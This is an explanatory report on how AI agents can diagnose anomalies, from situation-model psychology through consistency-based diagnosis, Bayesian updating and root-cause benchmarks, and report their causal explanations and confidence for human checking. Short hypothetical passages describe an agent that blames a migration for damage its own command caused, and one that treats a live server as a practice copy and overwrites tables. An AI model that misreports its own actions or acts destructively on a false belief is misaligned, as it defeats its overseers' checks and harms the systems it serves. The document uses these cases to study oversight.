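# How an AI agent can report its causal explanation of an anomaly, and its confidence in it, for human checking

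## What a causal situation model is and why an agent should report it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and then choosing its next action. Most agents now in use are language-model agents, built around a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text. The model reads a description of the task, issues commands to tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and reads their output. Eventually an agent encounters an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what it expected, such as a missing file or a test that passes when it should fail. The agent needs some explanation of why the anomaly occurred before it can sensibly choose what to do next.

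The right response to an anomaly depends on its cause. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up a customer database, and the agent finds that a table which held 40,000 records yesterday is now empty. If an overnight migration (a script that moves data from one layout to another) crashed halfway, the agent should restore the table from backup. But if an administrator emptied the table because the customers had asked the company to erase their data, restoring it would undo a deletion the company was obliged to make. The table looks the same in both cases, and the agent would use the same command to restore it.

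Someone at the company could probably settle the matter in a minute if the agent told them which explanation it was about to act on and how sure it was. Anthropic's Claude models made this kind of mistake in several incidents in 2026, when they misjudged whether the systems around them were real.

### The situation model in psychology

The idea of a situation model comes from research on reading. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) recounts that until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 argued that readers also represent the situation the text describes. Philip Johnson-Laird called this representation a mental model in his book, and Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch called it a situation model in theirs.

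A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows the difference. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. When tested later, they often mistook a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log, for the sentence they had heard. Others, who had heard that the turtles rested beside the log, rarely made this mistake. Only one pronoun changes in either case, but when the turtles are on the log, both wordings describe the same scene, and people had remembered the scene.

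Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish situation models from schemata, which are representations of stereotyped situations. People build situation models partly from schemata. For example, a person uses a schema of restaurant visits in general to help build a situation model of a particular Thursday lunch at a particular restaurant. Similarly, the agent with the empty table may know a good deal about how migrations fail and can use that knowledge, but it needs a representation of this table on this server this morning.

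Researchers usually describe situation models along five dimensions: time, space, causation, intention, and the people and objects involved. The findings on causation are the most relevant to anomalies. In one set of studies, people read that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the bonfire went out. They then answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than people who had instead read that Mark placed the bucket by the bonfire. The first group had connected the two events by recalling a general fact that the text never stated. Causal links usually depend on unstated facts like this one, and a link is unsound if the fact behind it is false.

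Readers also connect events that are far apart in a text, and these connections form a network more than a chain. An event can have several causes, as a brush fire might need both a drought and a discarded cigarette, or several effects, as when a tornado wrecks houses and overturns cars. Readers predict consequences less consistently. Early studies found that they did not do so as they read, but later ones found that they do when the text leaves few possibilities open. Deliberately explaining a text seems to help readers understand it. High-school students told to explain every process in a text about blood circulation scored 10% better on a comprehension task than a control group.

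*From Words to Worlds*, a review of 25 years of this research, covers how the concept has since been extended from text to films, comics and everyday events. An agent similarly has to fit different kinds of evidence into one account, including command output, error messages and instructions it only partly remembers.

### Making the model causal

An agent's situation model is its representation of its current circumstances: what is present, what is happening and why. A causal situation model also includes the agent's explanation of which causes produced the observations, by what steps, and on what assumptions. It has five parts, which the empty table can illustrate.

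| Part | If the migration crashed | If an administrator erased the data |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The table is empty; the schedule lists a migration for 02:00 | The same |
| Candidate cause | The disk filled up during the migration | Customers asked the company to erase their records |
| Causal links | Script clears the old table, disk fills, copying stops, table stays empty | Request arrives, administrator runs a deletion, table is empty |
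| Assumptions | The script clears before it copies; nobody else touched the table | The request covered every record in the table |
| Predictions | The migration log ends in a disk error | The access log contains a delete command from the administrator's account |

Each of the two right-hand columns is a hypothesis, one candidate explanation of the anomaly. The agent's diagnosis is the hypothesis it reports as the explanation, though it may be a set of hypotheses if the evidence does not single one out. The row of links gives the causal path, the chain of effects from the root cause to the observed symptom. The predictions are probably the most useful row for checking the agent's work, because they differ between the two hypotheses and a person can look up the answer.

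What makes a link causal, as opposed to a mere regularity? Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review robots that explain failed plans and perceptual anomalies to people, and they order the field by a ladder that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie proposed. Its three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining, and each has its own kind of probability:

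- Seeing: P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x.
- Doing: P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y given that one brings x about by acting, and then observes z.
- Imagining: P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what in fact happened.

An agent that has processed thousands of server logs may have learned that empty tables often go with crashed migrations, which is knowledge of the "seeing" kind. To explain why this particular table is empty, it needs the "imagining" kind. It has to work out whether the records would still be there if the migration had never run. Even when the general association is strong, the answer can still be no, because an administrator may have deleted the records before the migration ran.

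Marfil and colleagues also take up the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. They add that people usually want to know why an event happened rather than a particular alternative. For example, a database engineer might ask why a table is empty rather than half full. Saying only that the migration crashed doesn't answer that, because a crash could as easily have left the table half full.

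### Explaining to someone who can disagree

An agent's causal situation model is useful to others only once the agent communicates it. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, describe simply what this involves. The explainer and the explainee each attend to some of a situation's many features, so each holds a partial situation model. Each also has a view of relevance, meaning a rationale for picking those features. The rationale may rest on single features, on clusters of features, on a belief that supports predictions, or on a policy that ties situations to actions. An explanation brings their situation models and views of relevance into rough agreement, often so that the explainee will do something.

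The explainer and the explainee can each make two kinds of move. The explainer aligns situation models by pointing out features, such as the empty table and the migration log that stops at 02:14, and aligns relevance by giving the rationale that a log that stops early suggests a crash. The explainee can challenge the situation model by disputing a feature, for instance by saying that the log belongs to a different server. The explainee can also challenge relevance by proposing another reading or asking a what-if question, such as whether the log would also stop at 02:14 if somebody had cancelled the job.

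People can agree on which features matter and still explain them differently. Baber and colleagues illustrate this with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which various documents mention boxes of "machine parts", boxes of "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. Two analysts can look at the same highlighted words and disagree because one of them believes that the innocent labels are a cover and that all the boxes hold the powder. A display of highlighted words would not reveal this difference in belief.

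They argue that much work on explainable AI leaves out the challenges, with the system giving its reasons and the user accepting them. They describe a stock-market monitor that shows a trader which features triggered an alert but gives the trader no way to question the beliefs behind it. An agent that reports only "table empty, log truncated, restoring backup" has the same defect. The person can confirm that the table is empty and the log is truncated without learning that the agent has assumed nobody else touched the table.

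Baber and colleagues also warn that people's situation models may well be causal, whereas machines' models are more likely to rest on correlation, regression, distance or similarity. A human reader can then mistake a correlation for a cause and expect it to hold in circumstances where it does not. They raise a related concern about saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a system, because it is hard to tell from the map whether the system used those parts at all.

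They were writing mainly about image classifiers, alert systems and planners. The risk of misreading seems greater with language-model agents, because these agents write in ordinary causal prose. "The migration crashed and left the table empty" sounds like a claim about how the failure happened, whatever computation produced it. Some language models may well represent causes, but the wording of a report is very weak evidence of whether the model that wrote it does.

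Giving a person a report also doesn't guarantee that they will check it. In a road-traffic experiment by Morar and Baber, participants chose how to manage a motorway ramp and then compared their answer with a computer's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong. They often treated the suggestion as something to confirm, and commonly failed to notice when it referred to a different ramp. Baber and colleagues think this problem is worst when the computer is right more than 80% of the time but not always, because catching its errors then takes more scrutiny than a bad computer or a perfect one would require.

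### Goal-driven autonomy and the place for a human check

Agents that explain anomalies before acting are older than language-model agents. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a general scheme, goal-driven autonomy, and an agent that follows it, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). In this scheme, a planner receives a model of the environment, the current state and a goal. It returns a sequence of actions and a sequence of expectations, which are conditions that should hold after each action. While the plan runs, the agent goes through four steps.

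1. Detect a discrepancy, by comparing the new state with the expectation for that point in the plan.
2. Generate an explanation, a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy.
3. Formulate a goal that responds to the discrepancy, given the explanation.
4. Manage the goals, which means adding, dropping or changing pending ones and handing the next to the planner.

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes how ARTUE carries out the first two. ARTUE finds discrepancies by set difference, listing the facts that appear in only one of the two states. It builds explanations with an assumption-based truth maintenance system, which records the assumptions each conclusion depends on. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) calls ARTUE's reasoning abductive, meaning that it works back from observed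 effects to hidden facts that would account for them. ARTUE then forms goals that take those facts into account. Molineaux and colleagues tested it in a Navy training simulation and found that every component, including explanation, contributed to its performance.

Some anomalies need no response. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2019), in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of unexpected loud music, which is a problem for a student revising for an exam but not for the same student doing laundry. They call a discrepancy a problem when no plan can achieve one of the agent's goals without removing it, and when an explanation traces it to a root cause that the agent did not intend. Their test case is a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a shipping lane. The vehicle carries on after meeting an unexpected mine outside the lane, but when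 it meets another inside the lane, it explains it and adopts a new goal.

The new goal depends on how far back the explanation reaches. At one point, Kondrakunta and colleagues trace such a mine to an enemy submarine that laid it, and the resulting goal is to apprehend the enemy vessel. At another, the root cause is the mine's presence in the lane, and the goal is to remove it. Both explanations could be true of the same mine. A person who saw only the goal might be baffled by the plan to apprehend a vessel, or satisfied with the plan to remove the mine without learning that a submarine was nearby. The researchers also wrote their agent's library of explanations by hand, and they assume that exactly one will match each problem. That assumption fails for the agent with the empty table, which has two matching explanations.

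*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) maps the scheme onto the observe, orient, decide, act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. It places detecting and explaining discrepancies under "orient", and forming goals and planning under "decide". Between these two steps is a good place for an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts, because the agent has produced its explanation but has not yet built a plan on it.

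Having a person check the agent's explanation of every anomaly is impractical for most uses. According to Aha's article, goal reasoning is useful when the human operator is not always available, since an operator who was always there could steer the agent directly. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks and cannot stop to ask about every mine. An agent in a company's computer system can usually reach somebody, but each question takes up that person's attention, and people who get too many questions will start approving explanations without checking them. The agent therefore needs some way to tell which explanations to ask about.

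T-ARTUE, Powell and colleagues' version of ARTUE, was an early attempt at this. It learned from an expert which goals to choose, and was more likely to ask when its situation was less like its stored cases. In tests with an automated stand-in for the expert, which also criticised its mistakes after each trial, it held 90% of the best achievable performance after 5 trials in one scenario and 15 in another. Less criticism mostly just slowed its learning. With no criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because its questions could not correct a wrong assumption it had made early on. This is consistent with how it decided when to ask, because an agent that finds a close match among its stored cases is unlikely to ask, even if the lesson it took from them is wrong.

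T-ARTUE's questions to the expert were about goals. The expert saw a description of the situation and chose what to pursue, or confirmed rules such as "seek shelter when there are signs of a storm". None of the questions asked the expert to judge the agent's explanation of why the storm signs had appeared. This hardly matters for storms, but it matters a great deal for the empty table, because "restore the missing records" sounds like a good goal to anyone who has not heard about the erasure request.

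### What the agent reports, what it represents and what is true

ARTUE's explanation is a data structure that the goal-forming step takes as input, so anyone who prints it can see what that step will use. With a language-model agent, there is no guarantee that the explanation it reports is the one its next step will use.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one run. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. A report differs from both because the agent writes it for a person and may leave out or rearrange earlier actions, observations and reasoning.

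Stated confidence is the agent's reported probability that its diagnosis is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct diagnoses. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. An agent that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which diagnoses to check.

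What an agent reports, what it internally represents, and what is true may all differ. "Represents" here means whatever state of the network actually steers the agent's behaviour, and does not imply that the agent is conscious of anything. For example, an agent may report that a migration crashed when it internally represents something else, and the migration may not have crashed.

The agent's causal model may also represent a crash when in fact the administrator erased the data. This is an ordinary mistake that anyone who checks the access log will find, and a well-calibrated confidence figure will have indicated roughly how likely it was.

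Suppose instead that the migration did crash, so the report is true, but the agent is acting on a representation of the server as a practice copy on which nothing matters. The person checks the log, sees the disk error and approves the restoration. While restoring the table, the agent carelessly overwrites two others. Checking the diagnosis against the facts could not have caught this, because the diagnosis was correct.

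A third possibility is that the agent represents the true cause but reports a different one. For example, one of its own earlier commands might have emptied the table, and its later actions might clearly account for this, yet it blames the migration in its report.

A report is faithful if it matches the beliefs and reasons that drive the agent's behaviour. This is different from calibration, which is how well the report matches the truth, and an agent can do well on either while failing the other. Baber and colleagues assumed that deep-learning systems cannot introspect on their own processes. Language models can now describe their own reasoning fluently when asked, but those descriptions may not be accurate. The person at the company can read the report and check the logs for much of what happened. The agent's internal state is harder to check, because researchers have to infer it from how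 the agent behaves when they change its circumstances or from measurements inside the network.

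## Building the situation model: rival causes and the evidence for each

To build an explanation that people can check, an agent records the anomaly, lists possible causes, works out what it would observe if each were true, and then looks for those observations. Researchers developed much of the theory for this in the 1980s to diagnose faulty electronic circuits, and it applies fairly well to software.

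Our example is an online shop, with invented numbers. Checkout errors normally affect 0.2% of attempts. This morning the rate jumped to 9%, and an agent with access to the shop's logs and servers has to find out why.

### Recording the anomaly

The agent should first write down what it observed, what it expected, and where the expectation came from, because an apparent anomaly can easily come from comparing figures that measure different things. The 0.2% failure rate might be a monthly average, while the 9% might cover only five minutes in the middle of the night. If only 11 people tried to check out in those five minutes, one failed card would produce the 9% rate.

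*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this check a formal step for agents that operate engineering software. Before declaring an anomaly, the framework compares the objects, configurations, operating conditions, units, time windows and data quality behind the two values. To count as an anomaly, a deviation must persist and be relevant to an engineering requirement, and all of these must correspond. If they don't, the framework records that the observations are insufficient rather than that nothing is wrong.

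Suppose the shop's agent finds that the 9% failure rate is based on 12,000 attempts over half an hour, that the rate at the same time last week was 0.2%, and that both figures count the same kind of failure. Then the anomaly is real, and the agent can start looking for causes.

### Listing the causes and drawing the links

The agent gives each candidate cause a prior, which is its probability before the agent looks at further evidence.

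| Candidate cause | Prior | Causal path | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deployment | 0.45 | New code has a bug, a step of the checkout breaks, checkout fails | Errors only on servers with the new version |
| Database | 0.25 | Queries slow down, the shop cannot save orders, checkout fails | Slow queries, whichever server sends them |
| Payment provider | 0.20 | Provider responds slowly, payment calls time out, checkout fails | Timeouts on old and new versions alike |
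| Something else | 0.10 | Unknown | Nothing definite |

The deployment has the highest prior because a new version went live on half the servers shortly before the errors rose. Ideally the priors would come from the shop's records of past incidents. Often the agent will have to guess them, and it should tell the reader when it does.

A structural causal model makes the causal paths precise. It has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and an equation for every other variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. Here is a stripped-down model of one server, in which every variable is true or false:

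- N := R. The server runs the new version (N) if the release has reached it (R).
- T := (N and B) or P. A payment call times out (T) if the server runs the new version and that version has a bug (B), or if the provider is slow (P).
- E := T or D. Checkout fails (E) if the payment call times out or the database is down (D).

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the other way round. Modeling an action means replacing the equation for the variable it sets. If an engineer restores the old version on a server, "N := R" becomes "N := false" and the other equations stay the same. If an engineer blocks all payment calls as a test, "T := true" replaces the equation for T. The resulting timeouts are not evidence about the provider, although timeouts during normal operation would be.

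The agent can also use the model to work out whether a particular checkout would have failed on the old version. It infers the background variables from what it has observed, replaces the equation for N, and recalculates E. If the bug was the only fault, E becomes false, so the new version caused the failure. If the provider was also slow, the checkout would have failed anyway.

People who know a system can rule out many causal links in advance. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system now going into use at a Bosch plant. The system learns causal links from sensor data, discards any that break rules written by experts, and ranks the possible causal paths to a fault for the operators. On a grinding line, the rules allow a control setting to affect a measurement at the same stage or a later one, but a measurement can affect only later measurements.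 Similarly, a release that went live at 09:40 cannot explain errors at 09:10. A link that passes rules like these may still be false.

### Diagnosis as restoring consistency

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) formally defined which explanations belong on the list of rival causes. He starts from a description of how a system behaves when all its components work, then looks for the components that would have to be broken for the description to fit what happened.

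Call the system description SD, the set of components COMPONENTS and the observations OBS, and let AB(c) mean that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which the following is consistent:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ}

In other words, assuming that everything in Δ is broken and everything else works leads to no contradiction. "Minimal" means that no smaller set within Δ also meets this condition. A two-component diagnosis and a one-component diagnosis can therefore both be minimal, as long as the first does not include the component in the second.

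Reiter illustrates this with a small circuit that *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) also uses. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

The method looks for conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working. {A1, M1, M2} is one, because if all three worked, A1 would output 12. {A1, A2, M1, M3} is another. If A1 and M1 worked, M2 must have output 4, and if A2 and M3 also worked, A2 would have output 10. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. Here there are four: {A1}, {M1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

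This method doesn't need a catalogue of the ways things break, and it returns every rival instead of just the first that fits. The shop's agent could do something similar by listing its assumptions, such as "the database is healthy" and "the new version handles payments like the old one", and working out which of them can't all be true together. But no diagnosis will include an assumption the agent never wrote down.

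However, consistency is a weak requirement. {A1} qualifies as a diagnosis because a broken adder might output anything, including 10. Reiter's definition doesn't require a diagnosis to explain how the adder broke or why the fault produced that number, so a diagnosis can lack much of the causal path that a causal situation model should contain.

### Choosing the next observation

An agent with four diagnoses left should choose a measurement whose result depends on which one is correct. Reiter showed that a measurement which contradicts none of the current diagnoses leaves the list unchanged. For example, an agent that suspects the payment provider learns very little from reading another thousand lines of timeout errors, because the other causes can produce timeouts too.

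De Kleer and Williams turned this into a calculation. They measure uncertainty about the candidates by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and approaches zero as one of them becomes nearly certain. For each measurement x that it could make, their program works out the entropy that would remain after each possible result vₖ, and weights it by the probability of that result:

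expected entropy after measuring x = Σₖ P(x = vₖ) · H(candidates, given x = vₖ)

The program makes the measurement with the lowest expected entropy, updates the probabilities and repeats. It looks only one measurement ahead, because evaluating whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation. In later work on diagnosing circuits with as few measurements as possible, Siddiqi and Huang still describe this approach as the state of the art.

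Their simplest example is a row of four inverters, components that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The input is correct and the final output is wrong. If all four are equally likely to have failed, the best place to measure is the middle of the row, as in a binary search. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to have failed as each of the others, the best place is directly after the first.

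De Kleer and Williams also ran the program on the circuit with the adders, giving each component an independent 1% chance of failure. They made M2 and A2 faulty so that the two faults cancelled at A2's output. After the program received both adders' outputs, {A1} and {M1} each had a probability of 0.478. The program then measured M1's output, which was correct, and raised the probability of {A1} to 0.942.

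But A1 was working correctly. The next measurement showed that M2 was faulty, and after one more, {M2, A2} had a probability of 0.970. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped this run at the wrong answer. The calculation was still correct, since a candidate at 0.942 should turn out wrong about one time in 17.

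Some of their assumptions fit a live computer system badly: that components fail independently, that measuring doesn't disturb the system, that values stay fixed once measured, and that all measurements take the same effort. In an online shop, one bad release can break several services together, and a heavy diagnostic query can slow a struggling database. Checking a log may take a second, while getting an answer from the payment provider may take an hour. An agent should probably weigh the expected reduction in entropy from each check against the time it takes and the disruption it may cause.

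### Working through the checkout errors

The agent begins with the error logs, which show that calls to the payment provider are timing out. To update its probabilities, it needs a likelihood for each cause, which is the probability of seeing these timeouts if that cause were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the results add up to 1.

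| Candidate cause | Prior | Likelihood of timeouts | After timeouts | Likelihood that only new-version servers time out | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deployment | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Database | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Payment provider | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

For the deployment, 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The four products add up to 0.375, and 0.09 / 0.375 = 0.24. The deployment's probability falls from 0.45 to 0.24 because most bugs in a new version would cause something other than payment timeouts. The payment provider is now the most probable cause at 0.48, and an agent in a hurry could stop here and blame it, citing plenty of log extracts.

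Suppose the agent can either compare servers by version or check whether database queries have slowed down. The entropy of its beliefs about the cause is now 1.76 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the chance of finding slow queries is 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 under the four causes in order, checking the database would reduce the expected entropy to 1.53 bits. Comparing the servers would reduce it to 1.41 bits, so the agent should do that. The comparison is more useful mainly because the chances of its possible results differ greatly between the two leading causes.

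The agent finds that the timeouts occur only on servers with the new version. The likelihoods for this finding have to take the timeouts as given. For example, if the deployment is to blame and payment calls are timing out, there is a 0.8 chance that only new-version servers are affected. The products are now 0.192, 0.020, 0.024 and 0.016, which add up to 0.252. Dividing 0.192 by this total gives a probability of 0.76 that the deployment is the cause.

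The timeouts were good evidence for the provider, because they were 4.5 times as likely if the provider was the cause as if the deployment was. But the finding about versions is 16 times as likely under the deployment as under the provider, because servers with the old version call the same provider and get through. The deployment also had the higher prior probability, so the final odds are 8 to 1 in its favour.

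The deployment's probability of 0.76 depends on the agent's guesses. If the agent had swapped the priors of the deployment and the database, the deployment would still be the most likely cause, but at 0.58. Whether 0.76 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Designs for language-model agents

The shop has four candidate causes, but a large cloud system may have hundreds of services that could each be at fault. A language model cannot read all their logs at once. If it summarises them as it goes, it may drop a detail that later turns out to matter.

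Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, address this with an agent called EoG (Explanations over Graphs). It works on a dependency graph, whose nodes are services and other parts of the system and whose edges are the connections along which faults spread. An ordinary program chooses which node to visit and keeps the records. At each node, the language model sees only local evidence, such as that node's logs, and messages about its neighbours. It then picks one of four labels:

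- Healthy: the node is working normally.
- Origin: something changed at the node that explains the incident.
- Symptom: the node is failing, but the cause lies elsewhere.
- Defer: the evidence is inconclusive.

Whenever a node's label changes, the program notifies the node's neighbours and puts them back in the queue. This is adapted from belief propagation, which passes probabilities around a network, but EoG passes labels and summaries of evidence instead. A node whose label keeps flipping is labelled "defer" so that the process ends. EoG's explanation consists of the origins that have no other origin upstream. Jha and colleagues describe this as the minimal set of origins that explains all the anomalies.

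In one example, a frontend calls a gateway, which calls a processor, which calls a database. Users see errors at the gateway. The agent follows the failed calls down to the database, finds that it has run out of memory, and labels the database the origin of the errors. Many investigations would end there, and somebody would restart the database.

EoG visits the database again and finds that incoming requests are 30% above normal, so it changes the label to "symptom". It then finds that the processor is receiving 25% more traffic than usual and the gateway 20% more, and the frontend's logs show that a flash sale has started. The database had run out of memory, but restarting it would have helped only until the memory filled again.

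EoG assumes that the relevant data exists and the agent can retrieve it, that the language model labels nodes correctly from local evidence, and that some path connects the true origin to the alerts. Its explanation is minimal only within the part of the graph it has discovered. If it finds no origin, it ranks the most likely nodes and signals that it is uncertain. Unlike the checkout calculation, it doesn't give probabilities for rival explanations, so a reader cannot tell how much more likely the top one is than the others.

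The framework from Wang and colleagues keeps separate records of support, refutation and unknowns for each hypothesis. A reliable observation that contradicts a necessary link refutes the hypothesis, however much support it has. An unknown never counts as support, and the framework doesn't require a single root cause. If several hypotheses remain, it lists the checks that would distinguish them. If those hypotheses call for conflicting repairs, it requests more checks, isolates the problem or refers it to a person.

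In the shop, the record for the payment provider might list the timeouts as support and the successful calls from old-version servers as evidence against. It might list as unknown whether the provider changed its rules this morning in a way that affects only the new version's requests. Unlike the bare figure of 0.10, that entry gives an engineer something to look up. The framework is mostly a specification so far, and Wang and colleagues' prototypes cover only selected parts of it. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) presents an earlier design with a similar aim, a system for self-driving vehicles that arranges its explanation as a tree of arguments, which people can query about its support and about counterfactuals.

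Sometimes the agent itself caused the problem. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "causal error graph" to diagnose trajectories in which an agent failed its task. The graph has separate nodes for events, anomalies, errors and failures. In the paper, "anomaly" means only a surface irregularity, such as a repeated command, which is narrower than its usual meaning in this report. An error is a misstep that helped cause the failure, and a failure is a bad task outcome.

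Suppose the shop's agent runs the same log query four times (an anomaly), reads the log of the wrong server (an error) and ends up blaming the wrong cause (a failure). Every error in the graph must be attached to the event where it happened and lead to a failure through causal links. Anomalies are recorded but get no causal links, so the repeated query isn't treated as a cause just because it looks odd. The categories of error and failure include "other". The software automatically repairs some violations of the structural rules, so a well-formed graph is not evidence that its causal links are true.

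### How this step goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to consider only one hypothesis. Jha and colleagues found that agents sometimes settle on a cause and skip the rest of their investigation plan. A slow payment provider would make the timeouts 90% likely, but the agent also needs to know how likely they would be under another cause. If every cause made timeouts 90% likely, seeing them would not favor any one cause. An agent should therefore name at least one rival cause that predicts something different, and check that prediction.

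The true cause may also be missing from the list. In Reiter's example, someone measures the output of multiplier M2 in the faulty circuit and gets 5. Two of the four diagnoses predicted 6 and the other two predicted 4, so the measurement rules out all of them. The method then replaces them with four new diagnoses, each with three broken components.

Probabilities over a fixed list give no such warning, because they always add up to 1 and one cause always ranks highest. The agent should therefore reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it finds that all the new-version servers are in one network zone, and that an unrelated email service in that zone is also timing out on its outside calls. This would be surprising under any of the named causes, so the agent gives it a likelihood of 0.02 under the deployment, 0.05 under either the database or the provider, and 0.5 under "something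 else", which includes a network fault. The probability of "something else" then rises from 0.06 to 0.57, and the agent should start naming possibilities within it.

If the agent had left "something else" off its list, the same evidence would have made the deployment the most probable cause, at 0.64. Leaving a cause out gives it a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise whatever the evidence. The total before dividing can warn of this mistake. Without "something else" it is about 0.03, which means that what the agent saw had only a 3% chance of happening under its model. The likelihoods for "something else" are hard to set because nobody knows what is in it, but a rough guess is much better than leaving it out.

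Counting the same evidence twice can do as much damage. Suppose the shop's dashboard draws its timeout graph from the error log. An agent that updates on both will raise its probability that the payment provider is the cause from 0.48 to 0.77, even though the graph adds no new evidence. After it compares the servers, it will give the deployment a probability of 0.54, instead of the 0.76 it would have reached by counting the log once.

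Wang and colleagues trace where each piece of evidence came from. In their example, two engineering reports seem to confirm each other but rest on the same faulty simulation mesh. A shared source matters only if an error in it could affect the conclusion. They also have the system check the origins again after the work is done, because two tools meant to be independent may have read the same cached file.

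Finally, an agent may treat a lack of evidence against its favoured explanation as evidence for it. Suppose that after seeing the timeouts, it checks the payment provider's status page and finds no outage listed. How much this counts against the provider depends on how reliably the page shows real outages. If the page lists only 30% of them within the first half hour, the probability of seeing no outage listed is 0.7 if the provider is the cause and about 1 if something else is. The provider's probability of being the cause therefore falls only from 0.48 to 0.39. If the page fails to load, that probability should stay at 0.48, and the agent should record the provider's status as unknown.

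## Checking the causal path from the cause to the symptom

The shop's agent now estimates a probability of 0.76 that the new deployment caused the checkout errors. Even if the agent is right about the cause, the repair depends on how the deployment produced the errors.

Suppose the release included a settings file that cut the number of payment calls each server can make at once from 50 to 5. Calls now queue for a free connection, and many time out waiting. The agent never opens that file. It has seen plenty of releases with slow code, so it reports that the new payment code is slow and proposes raising the time limit on payment calls from 5 seconds to 30. An engineer who confirms that only the new version has timeouts may well approve the higher limit. Customers would then wait up to 30 seconds at checkout, and the queue would get longer.

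The agent's report is an ungrounded diagnosis because it names a right cause without giving a correct causal path to the symptom. Sometimes this does no harm. In this case, rolling back to the old version would have fixed the shop whichever account was true. But if a rollback isn't possible, for instance because the release also changed the database layout, the engineer has to rely on the agent's account of the mechanism.

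### OpenRCA 2.0

OpenRCA, one of the best-known benchmarks for root cause analysis of software failures, has 335 incidents from telecoms, banking and an online market. The label for each incident gives the faulty component, the time and the reason, but not the path from the fault to the symptom. An agent can therefore score well on identifying the component by matching patterns, such as blaming the database whenever a database looks busy.

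*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing paths using fault injection, which means breaking part of a working system on purpose. Because the researchers know what they broke, they can trace the fault's effects forward, step by step, to the symptom. Someone who labels an ordinary incident has to work backward from the symptom and choose among all the causes that could have produced it. The agent faces the same problem, and the labeller can make the same mistakes.

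The benchmark has 500 cases. In a May 2026 snapshot of the data, *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), 314 cases come from a train-ticket application, 132 from a hotel-booking application and 54 from a demonstration web shop. Each case includes a record of the injected faults, a graph of how they spread, and logs, measurements and request traces from before and during the failure. The longest path in a case passes through about three and a half services on average and nine at most. Some cases have several root causes; in one hotel case, two services were at fault together.

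Fang and colleagues tested 11 language models. On average, the models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but gave a verified path from that service to the symptom in only 61.5%. So in about 19% of the cases where a model named a correct service, it did not give a verified path.

The fall from 76.0% to 20.7% means that in more than half of all cases, the model named a correct service but missed another cause or added a wrong one. An engineer who approved a repair based on such a diagnosis would leave a fault in place or repair something that already worked.

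### Naming services and linking them

Several of the same researchers looked more closely at the links. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, collected 5,000 trajectories from nine agent designs on the train-ticket application. At the end of each run, the agent had to name the root cause and draw the path by which the fault spread. Lu and colleagues compared its links with a path that they had annotated by hand:

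link score = 2 × (links in both) / (links the agent drew + links in the annotated path)

For example, if the annotated path has three links and the agent draws three, two of them correct, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. No design averaged more than 0.67, even on the cases where it named the right cause. Applying the same formula to the services alone, without the links between them, gave scores of up to 0.83. An agent can score low without drawing false links, because a fault can spread along several branches and an agent that reports only one of them loses marks for the others.

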